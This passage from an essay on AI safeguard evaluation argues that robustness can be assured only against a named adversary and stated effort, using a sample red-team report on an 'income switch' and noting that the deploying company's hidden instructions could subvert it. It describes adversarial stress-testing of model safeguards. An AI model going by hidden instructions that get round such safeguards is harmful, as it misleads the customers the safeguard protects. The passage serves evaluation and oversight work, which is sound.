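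A more basic objection is that no finite search can rule out a stronger adversary. Carlini and colleagues accept this and call robustness "a negative goal", because proving it would mean showing that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of.

The best reply is that a designer can offer assurance against a named adversary and a stated amount of effort, as a safe's rating might specify how long it resists certain tools. For the income switch, the report might read:

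*In October 2026, the switch held for all twenty turns in 97 of 100 new conversations. A tester who knew how it worked and could write any message, but not change the model, searched for ten days after the last repair and found no further failures.*

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case, a structured argument that uses evaluation results to support a claim about a system's safety. Setting out the argument helps critics identify which step they reject. For example, a critic can object that ten days is too short without disputing the other results.

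This reply works only if the named adversary is realistic. A company could choose a weak one, such as a user who mentions income once, and truthfully report that the switch passed. In the flight example, the company that runs the assistant writes the hidden instructions and may profit from recommending expensive seats, so it has the clearest motive to get around the switch. An evaluation that left out hidden instructions, or that the company ran alone, would give customers little assurance that the switch works against the company. The stated effort also needs a date, because better tools could shorten a ten-day search to an afternoon.
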